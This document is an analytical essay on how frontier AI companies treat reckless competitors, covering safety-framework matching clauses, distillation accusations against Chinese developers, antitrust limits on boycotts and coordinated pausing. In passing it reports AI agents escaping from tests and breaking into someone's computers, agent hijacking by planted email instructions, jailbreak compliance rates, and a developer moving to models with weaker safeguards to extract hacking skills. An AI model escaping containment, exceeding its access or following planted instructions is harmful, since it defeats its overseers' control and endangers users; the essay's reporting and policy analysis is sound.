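There are good reasons for this solidarity. If several companies' agents are escaping from tests, the cause probably lies in how the industry trains and contains them, and condemning one company would hide that. Harsh punishment would also discourage the next company from admitting to an attack that nobody has traced. The nuclear industry's institute similarly treated an accident at one plant as a lesson for all the others.

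It was also convenient for Anthropic, which could hardly condemn OpenAI without inviting questions about its own tests, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But a wish to avoid scrutiny doesn't explain Amodei's essay very well, because the essay drew more attention to the attack, described the danger in alarming terms, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

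Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suggested a more plausible self-interested motive. Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down, and a slower race might preserve its lead. Karpf accepted that commercial competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal, so it was received more warmly than the criticism of 2025, but agreeing with an essay is also much easier than letting in an outside evaluator.

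OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

Competitors treated OpenAI more gently than xAI, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into someone's computers and xAI had failed to publish a system card. This fits the prediction that established firms are harder on newcomers. But OpenAI disclosed what had happened, while xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed, and it is reasonable to be harder on a company that keeps its failures private. The delayed system cards at Google and OpenAI in 2025 are a better comparison for xAI's case. Marks had excused those delays in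 part because both companies had at least tested their models, so he applied the same standard to all three companies, although his own employer met it.

### Clauses that permit matching

A company that thinks a competitor is reckless can also lower its own safeguards. Several frontier AI companies have reserved the right to do this in their *safety frameworks*, the documents in which they promise to add protections as their models become more dangerous.

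OpenAI's clause attracted the most attention. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the competitor has released such a system and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

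Google and Anthropic had similar provisions before that. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

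The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to hold back whenever the required safeguards were not ready, in effect basing the whole policy on a condition that had been in a footnote. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

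The best argument for such clauses concerns *marginal risk*, the danger that one more unprotected model adds when a similar one is already available. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a competitor, a company that refuses to give them protects few people. It still pays for its safeguards, which also turn away some legitimate users, such as biologists. If careful companies lose customers as a result, they have less money for safety research and less influence on everyone else. Publishing a clause with conditions is also better than quietly ignoring promises under pressure.

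But the added risk may not be small. Suppose that 100 people want to misuse AI. Twenty are determined and will look for whichever model helps them, while the other 80 will only try the chatbot they already use. A reckless company with 5% of the market will help the 20 and four of the others. If a careful company with half the market then drops its safeguards, it will help 40 more, and the total rises from 24 to 64. The marginal risk argument holds for the determined 20, who may well be the ones who matter for biological weapons, since making those takes skill and patience. The argument is weak for harms that careless or impulsive people can cause, like making sexualised images of a classmate.

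The clauses could also lead companies to weaken their safeguards one after another. If two careful companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a third releases a comparable model that blocks 50%, each careful company could drop to 60% and still claim to be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards decides whether the condition has been met. If the third company releases its model's weights openly, it can't withdraw the model, so the others could keep using it as an excuse for weaker safeguards indefinitely.

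The threat of matching could deter a reckless competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing back is the only punishment available, and fear of it can keep both firms careful. A company that hoped to win customers by refusing fewer requests would lose that advantage if everyone copied it. But the clauses are badly designed for deterrence, because they make matching optional and allow it only if it does no harm. A threat works best when it is certain to be carried out and would hurt its target. A company such as xAI, which seems to think other chatbots refuse too much, might also welcome looser rules at its rivals.

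The record so far suggests that AI companies don't match a rival's weaker safeguards. Grok 4 came fairly close to the case OpenAI had described. By xAI's own figures, it had expert-level knowledge of biology, and it launched without meaningful safeguards. Eight days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with the stronger protections its framework requires for models with high biological capability. OpenAI and Google also tightened restrictions on their image tools after the January 2026 scandal. A competitor's failure seems to have made them more careful, at least in areas under public scrutiny.

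A company that distrusts its rivals may match their pace while keeping strong safeguards on every product, and it needs no clause or public announcement to do so. Marks said that companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, described colleagues there as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

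### The race to the top

Anthropic would rather get competitors to copy good practices than punish a reckless rival or match it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it works with recruits. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

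This avoids most of the problems with peer sanctions. The company needs no agreement with other firms, no evidence against the competitor and no power to exclude it. The company also attracts better recruits for itself, so it is less tempted to leave the work to others. And the competitor can adopt the practice without admitting it did anything wrong.

Amodei named no company that had changed in this way, but even xAI shows signs of copying its competitors. For the Grok 4 model card, xAI measured flattery with a test from Anthropic and persuasion with one from OpenAI. Neither company had to force xAI to use its test. Competitors can easily run a good test once it is published, but holding back a model that does badly on it is much harder.

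Amodei admitted to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to improve its competitors' practices, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. This is the main objection in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". On that view, the extra influence isn't worth the acceleration, especially as Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

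The disagreement depends on whether the best current practices would make advanced AI acceptably safe if everyone adopted them. If so, it could be worth speeding up the field somewhat to spread them. Otherwise, the industry would reach dangerous systems sooner, with practices that are not enough. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, said in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That favours Mowshowitz's view, at least for the most powerful systems.

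Mowshowitz also had a smaller doubt about the recruits. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its values, so a competitor that hears the praise may overestimate how much a practice matters to applicants. He thought the results were usually good anyway.

The mechanism also depends on what recruits and customers want. Former xAI employees say people left over its lack of safety standards, and the company carried on without them. It sold Grok to people who found other chatbots too restrictive, and promised in the Grok 4.5 card not to restrict any legitimate use. For those customers, a competitor's stricter safeguards are a reason to choose Grok.

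## Are safety charges against Chinese AI developers a sanction or a trade barrier?

American AI companies have treated Chinese developers much more harshly than they treated xAI. The American companies have refused Chinese developers access to models, accused them by name, shared evidence about them and asked the US government to act. Chinese companies offer capable models cheaply, often as free downloads, so the complaints could be about recklessness, competition or both.

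### What the American companies did

Most of the accusations concern distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The most valuable answers include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, because they also show how to reach the result.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms |
| February 2026 | OpenAI accuses DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee, and Anthropic publicly accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
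| June 2026 | Anthropic accuses Alibaba in a letter to lawmakers |
| July 2026 | Dario Amodei calls for tighter chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and compulsory safety tests |
| September 2026 | Anthropic describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and OpenAI accuses Moonshot |

In its February memo, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek used "obfuscated" methods to extract data from its servers, according to *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of "Free-Riding" on US AI Innovation Through Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic went further in its June letter, suggesting that the United States "penalize bad behavior". Anthropic also pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and so must answer to American regulators, according to Lawfare.

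The companies also helped each other. Anthropic said in February that it was giving other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities technical clues for recognising the accounts involved. Some of its partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped Anthropic work out who was responsible. Sharing this information is useful because a network that one company bans can move to another.

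The government soon made the same accusation. In an April memo, the White House complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, three federal agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

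### The evidence of copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and 23 million to Moonshot. It counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. Each of Alibaba's requests allegedly included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

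Anthropic accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding Kimi customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Moonshot then allegedly saved some of these exchanges for training. If this is true, Moonshot deceived its customers and exposed their data to a foreign company, which would be wrong even if distillation is acceptable.

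Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, so they have to take these numbers largely on trust. There is some corroboration, since data attached to the requests in the February campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the federal agencies reached similar conclusions. But the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data, and the American government is not neutral about Chinese AI.

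China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the charges as lacking "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It also claimed, without naming any of the companies, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

One accusation has less support. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). In its September report, however, Anthropic said the Chinese campaigns targeted its Opus models, which are less capable. Moonshot may have used both, but Anthropic did not confirm in that report that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

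It is also unclear how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI. The number of exchanges indicates how hard a company tried to copy Claude, but not how much of its model's ability came from copying.

Anthropic, which had earlier warned that copied models lose their safeguards, also found in its own research that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is a good reason to worry about distillation, but evidence of copying doesn't show that a developer is reckless. A developer can add safeguards to a distilled model or leave them out of one it built without copying.

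### The evidence on safeguards and security

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested the safeguards directly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

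CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will read them, for instance in an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. This security flaw mainly endangers the person using the agent, unlike weak safeguards, which mainly endanger other people.

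The Commerce Department presented these results as a national victory, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to read the evaluation carefully, but a gap of 94% to 8% would be hard to attribute to national bias in the scoring. Sceptics can also run similar tests themselves, because DeepSeek's models are free to download.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more recent case. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its ability to mount cyberattacks. They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code. K3 never turned one into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best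 American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, so these scores compare only the models' abilities. A criminal who uses the public version of one of those models has to get past its safeguards first. K3 is less capable at hacking but more likely to comply with hacking requests, and Moonshot can't take it back from people who have downloaded it. American open-weight models can't be recalled either, so that part of the complaint applies to open-weight models from any country.

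Chinese developers' own safety reporting is patchy. NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3, lists the model's training data and "testing properties" as undisclosed. NIST noted that Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, reported no results of its own on agent security for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek has done better, publishing a safety evaluation with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. It rated R1 about as safe as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and acknowledged that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks.

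CAISI's tests have gaps too. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, measured the model's abilities and how often it repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English), but reported no test of the model's safeguards. Political censorship is a legitimate concern for users, but measuring it doesn't show whether the model will help someone attack a hospital.

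### Cheap competition and the open-weights letter

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026, as Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reported. For many business tasks, a model eight months behind is good enough if its price is low.

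Chinese developers are still fairly small. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was a little over $200 million when investors valued it at more than $20 billion in May 2026, according to Gordon (2026). But a cheap alternative can force a company to lower its prices even if few customers switch. Michele Catasta of the software company Replit said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he welcomed. Chinese models aren't always cheaper, though. CAISI found in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

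After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials considered banning Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories, none of which sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

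In the letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that defenders need powerful models too, and that outsiders can find more flaws in a model they can inspect. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern.

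OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend. This was a marked change for OpenAI, which had featured in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) two days before the letter. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals. He also admitted that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". But he doubted that open models necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

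Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned the motives of everyone involved. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Replit wants cheaper AI. OpenAI may have feared that a government able to ban Chinese models would also interfere with OpenAI's models. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market over security concerns.

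### Does the motive matter?

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that scrutiny of open models could become *regulatory capture*, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian has an interest in the dispute too, and Anthropic later named SenseTime among the companies that had distilled Claude.

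It is reasonable to suspect that safety accusations against Chinese AI developers serve as a trade barrier. If Washington restricts Chinese models, American companies can charge more, a simple case of raising rivals' costs. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) pointed to the timing, with big American labs warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their commercial advantage.

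But a commercial motive doesn't make a charge false. The motive matters more when the accuser also controls the evidence, so people should be more careful about accepting Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges. It matters little for the jailbreak test in which DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests, because anyone with the model can repeat that test.

Even when a safety charge is true, the remedy can be a bad one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks were credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not keep dangerous capabilities from sophisticated attackers. A restriction might then raise prices for ordinary customers without stopping those attackers.

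### Signs of a double standard

xAI launched Grok 4 without meaningful safeguards, and the response from OpenAI and Anthropic was a few posts by their researchers. Neither company is known to have asked Washington to penalise xAI, and Anthropic later became one of the largest customers of xAI's parent company. The cases aren't identical, because nobody accused xAI of copying Claude through fake accounts. But if weak safeguards were the main complaint about Chinese developers, xAI should have been treated more like them.

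Anthropic's September report contains a smaller example. Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Anthropic named Z.ai and admitted that its own older model was an easier target, but didn't name the other American lab. It might have wanted to avoid directing attackers to that lab. Even so, it was discreet about an American competitor's weakness in a report that contains a long list of Chinese companies' offences.

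Anthropic has been more consistent about its commercial terms, since it also cut off OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI showed some restraint as well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, even as the White House was accusing Moonshot. OpenAI didn't make its own accusation until 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). If OpenAI had only wanted to hurt a competitor, it would probably have joined in sooner.

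ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the best test of whether a Chinese company benefits from behaving well. Its founder reportedly banned researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress. Anthropic hasn't accused ByteDance of distillation (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that the accusations are based on conduct rather than nationality, although Anthropic may have failed to detect distillation by ByteDance. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers still covers the company.

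**Can the target do anything to end the penalty?** The British drug association told Novo Nordisk what it had to do to be readmitted. Neither Anthropic's ownership rule nor the chip controls the company supports give Chinese companies a similar way to regain access. Even if DeepSeek adopted the best safeguards available, it still could not buy Claude or the most powerful American chips.

The rules Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic, his own company, to different degrees. He wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and these would delay Anthropic's releases if they found problems. The tests would probably be easier for Anthropic than for a small developer, though he supports exempting less capable models. The chip controls he also wants would burden Anthropic very little and would hold back its Chinese competitors.

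Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or repress its people, and he doesn't present chip controls mainly as a punishment for recklessness. On that view, a careful Chinese developer could be more dangerous than a careless one, because its models would work better for the army. The chip controls and the ownership ban are therefore better described as security measures against a rival government than as sanctions or trade barriers.

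The other measures are easier to classify. The distillation charges look like an attempt to enforce a commercial norm, backed by a plausible safety argument. The criticism of Chinese safeguards is based on good evidence, but American companies have criticized one another's safeguards far less forcefully.

### What the Chinese developers changed

Public accusations of copying do not appear to have embarrassed DeepSeek or Moonshot into stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek and 3.4 million by Moonshot. In the summer, it counted about 80 times as many for DeepSeek and nearly seven times as many for Moonshot, though the counts cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the exchanges.

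Banning accounts had limited success too. When Anthropic shut down one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. To make the copies less useful, Anthropic then had Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full and required suspicious users to prove their identity. Z.ai's retreat from Fable shows that such defences can work. Their main weakness is that developers can switch to models that are easier to exploit, as Z.ai did.

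There is even less evidence of better safeguards. Ten months after CAISI published its results on DeepSeek, Moonshot released a much more capable model that would still attempt cyberattacks on request. Moonshot is a different company, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek ignored the criticism. But no Chinese developer is publicly known to have strengthened its safeguards because American competitors complained.

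The American government was slow to impose penalties. Lawfare noted a Reuters report that officials had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist in June, but the administration held back. By mid-October it had neither blacklisted Chinese model developers over distillation nor banned their open models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), by CTB with Zhou Zhou.

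In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. This seems to have worried them much more than the accusations did. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027.

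Competitors are probably partly responsible for these delays. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributed the delays to both the new rule and OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences against distillation. The two arrived close together, so their effects on Z.ai are hard to separate. Moonshot's forecast is easier to attribute because it depends specifically on losing access to computers, and only the government can cut off that access on such a scale.

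Slower releases may reduce danger by giving everyone more time to prepare for each new model. EconoTimes observed that they also give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their customers. But slower releases don't give Moonshot and Z.ai any particular reason to test their models more carefully, and a developer short of computing power may be tempted to cut safety tests first.

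## Could AI companies lawfully exclude a reckless competitor?

Anthropic decided by itself to stop selling to Chinese-owned companies, and American competition law usually allows that. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed on the ban, it might well have been illegal, even if all three were sincerely worried about safety.

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids a firm to gain or protect a monopoly by improper means. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that isn't trying to create a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance the circumstances in which it will refuse to sell. A monopolist has less freedom, although courts rarely order one to do business with a competitor.

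A court can infer an illegal agreement from companies' behaviour, even if nothing was written down. If Google dropped a customer because it had read Anthropic's reasons for doing so and found them convincing, the two companies would have acted separately. If both dropped the customer the day after their executives met, and neither would have gained by acting alone, a jury could reasonably conclude that they had agreed.

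Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the firms can't defend themselves by showing that the agreement did some good. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to competition. Group boycotts can fall under either test, and the choice of test often decides the case. A company that wins a suit over a boycott can collect three times its losses.

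### Dresses, heaters, engineers, stationery and steel pipe

In the 1930s, American dress designers had no copyright in their designs, and cheap copies appeared soon after the originals. The Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members made more than 60% of the country's expensive dresses, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' books and fined members that supplied blacklisted shops. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was illegal and would have been even if copying were against the law. The Court objected to a private group writing rules for an industry and running its own tribunals to punish offenders.

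In the dispute over distillation, a pact among American AI companies to cut off anyone who sells a copied model would closely resemble the Guild's. Sharing technical clues about fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic has done, is legally safer. In 1925 the Court allowed cement makers to exchange details of contractors who were cheating them, because the makers had not agreed on what to do with the information.

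In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company sued after its gas heater twice failed to get the American Gas Association's safety seal. The company alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the association had no objective tests, and that competitors influenced the result. Gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for heaters without the seal, so customers could not use the heater. The lower courts dismissed the suit because the public did not seem worse off. The Supreme Court reinstated it and held that a boycott like this would be illegal even if the victim was too small for its loss to matter to the economy.

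The AI equivalent would be a certificate from a body run by leading developers, together with an agreement among cloud providers not to host uncertified models. A certificate that customers were free to ignore would carry much less legal risk.

The hardest case for AI companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. Without deciding whether this was true, the Court held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

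Safety can still matter indirectly. The Court accepted that some ethical rules promote competition, for example by helping customers judge what they are buying. If AI companies agreed on a common test of bioweapons knowledge and published everyone's scores, customers could compare models more easily and each company would have a reason to do well. But if the companies agreed to release nothing before March because rapid releases are dangerous, they would be arguing that competition itself causes the harm, and the Court rejected that argument when the engineers made it.

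By 1985 the Court had become more lenient about expulsions. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost a rebate of roughly $10,000 a year. The Court held that an expulsion, even without a hearing, is not illegal *per se* unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that shops need to compete.

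On that reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member or reject an applicant that failed to meet its published criteria, since developers outside it can still sell their models. The legal risk would be greater if cloud providers, insurers or government buyers started requiring membership.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that companies with a financial interest can't pack a standards vote and then claim immunity from antitrust law. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring and wanted a private fire-safety association to approve the pipe in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The association rejected the pipe by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8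 million, before trebling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, even though some of the steel makers' safety concerns about plastic may have been sincere.

### Asking the government to do it

Allied Tube had argued that its vote-packing was lobbying, which American law protects strongly. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, partly through organisations that looked independent. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in 1961, holding that the Sherman Act does not apply to a genuine campaign for legislation, even if its purpose is to ruin a competitor. Lawyers call this the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, after that case and a later one. The main exception is a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a rival with legal costs. The doctrine didn't protect Allied Tube because the fire-safety association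 was a private body.

OpenAI's memo to Congress about DeepSeek and Anthropic's letter about Alibaba are therefore almost certainly protected, and would be even if the two companies had written them together. But companies can't use a boycott to lobby when they stand to gain financially. In 1990 the Court ruled against defence lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused new court appointments until the city raised their fees.

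AI companies have more legal freedom to ask the government to shut down a competitor than to agree among themselves to stop selling to it. This makes some sense, because a government agency can hear the competitor's side and has no rival product to sell.

### European law

European Union law starts from a similar rule. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development." European authorities usually treat a collective boycott as having an anticompetitive object, so they don't have to prove its effects.

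Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 contains a written exception. An agreement is lawful if the companies prove that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

European courts have also allowed some restrictions on competition that serve the public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court upheld a Dutch rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2023 the court ruled that this defence doesn't cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A safety standard that happens to exclude careless developers might therefore fare better in Europe than in the United States, but an outright boycott probably would not. A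 frontier AI company that sells in both places must follow both sets of rules.

### Which responses are lawful?

No court has ruled on a boycott of an AI company for recklessness, so the classification below is an estimate based on the American cases.

| Response | Likely status | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| One company truthfully criticises a competitor or stops dealing with it | Lawful, unless it is protecting a monopoly | Colgate |
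| Several companies ask Congress or a regulator to act | Lawful | The railroads' campaign |
| Companies share details of fraudulent accounts, and each decides what to do | Lawful | The cement makers |
| An association expels a developer that fails its published criteria | Lawful if the developer can compete without it, otherwise doubtful | Northwest Wholesale Stationers |
| Cloud providers separately demand a certificate that the leading developers control | Doubtful | Allied Tube |
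| Developers agree to pause when a model fails a danger test | Doubtful | Professional Engineers |
| Developers and cloud providers agree to cut off an uncertified competitor | Unlawful | Radiant Burners |
| Developers agree not to sell to anyone who uses the competitor's models | Unlawful | Fashion Originators' Guild |

Exclusion tends to be legally safest when it does the target little harm. Trade associations have disciplined members most effectively when they could withhold insurance or supplies, but an antitrust suit is also most likely to succeed in those cases. Three of the Forum's six members, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, provide most of the world's rented cloud computing. An agreement among them to refuse service could seriously hurt many developers, so it would carry an enormous legal risk.

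Defending a doubtful case can also be expensive, even for companies that would eventually win. In August 2024 Musk's social network, X, sued a federation of advertisers, accusing it of organising a boycott through its programme for avoiding harmful content. The federation closed the programme within days and said the allegations had drained its resources. A year later X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI under antitrust law over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones. Any group of companies that agreed to shun xAI should expect a lawsuit.

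### Coordinated pausing

Excluding a careless developer is one way to deal with it. Another is for every developer to promise in advance to stop when there is evidence of danger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon.
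2. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step is meant to remove the commercial penalty for finding a problem. A developer that stopped alone would fall behind competitors working on equally dangerous models, but if they all stop, their relative positions stay roughly the same.

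Unfortunately, the third step also makes the scheme legally risky. Competitors who agree to stop developing products are limiting output, and customers have to wait longer for better models. Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a major obstacle.

They described four versions of the scheme, and the risk differs between them. In the mildest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. This is fairly safe if each company decides for itself, but a company that announces it will pause if its competitors do is close to proposing an agreement. In the second version, developers formally agree to pause, which carries the greatest risk. In the third, one auditor tests everyone's models. That makes it harder for a trailing company to exaggerate a danger to stop the leader, but the developers have still agreed to stop together. The fourth version avoids the problem because a law requires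 developers to pause.

A pause would be easier to defend if it were short, covered only the capability that failed the test, and ended automatically once safeguards were ready. The companies could also argue that customers value a product more when they can trust it. After *Professional Engineers*, they would be unwise to rely on the argument that the pause prevented a catastrophe, even though preventing one would be its main purpose.

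### Amodei's plan and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a three-step plan for slowing AI development. In the first step, each frontier AI company would let outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

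Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible answer to the collective action problem, but it is also close to what an antitrust lawyer would fear, because firms that slow down together need not worry that a competitor will offer something better.

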